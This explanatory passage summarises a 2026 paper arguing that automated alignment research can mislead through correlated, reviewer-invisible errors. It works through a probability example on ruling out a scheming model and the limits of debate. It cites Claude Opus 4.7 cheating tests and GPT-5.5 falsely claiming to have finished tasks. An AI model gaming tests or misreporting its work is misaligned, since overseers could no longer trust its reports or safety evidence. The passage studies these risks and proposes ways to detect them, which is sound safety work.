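Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated alignment research could mislead people even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Human approval shapes the agents' work, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make errors that few human researchers would make or think to check for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

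Even accurate papers can add up to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Suppose the model is equally likely to be scheming or not, an honest model passes every test, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so a model that passes them all has about a 0.1% probability of scheming.

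Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 9%, roughly 90 times as high. Adding papers that share the assumption would hardly reduce that probability. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why counting papers can give false confidence.

AI research agents may share training data and methods, and human reviewers may share biases, so errors in different papers are likely to be linked. Some of these links will be hard to find because they appear only across a group of papers, not between any two of them. An agent could select a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but reviewers would then have to trust its selection.

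Debate does not yet solve this problem. It breaks a claim into steps that a judge can check and combines the results, usually as a logical argument. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment instead has to combine uncertain pieces of evidence whose errors are related. Irving's rule has a similar limit, because if two of the five answers behind a claim depend on the same assumption, one mistake can make both wrong, and a second mistake can reverse the majority.

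In many fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Relying on later work is riskier when the conclusion is that a powerful system is safe to release, because the first clear sign of the error could be serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues are making an argument about future research, and they do not estimate how often it would go wrong. They do cite early signs of unreliability in models from spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily.

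To find out which errors reviewers miss, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest testing non-experts on work that experts can check. A designer could add the same false assumption to several otherwise sound papers, then measure how many reviewers notice it and how much those who missed it lower their confidence when someone points it out.
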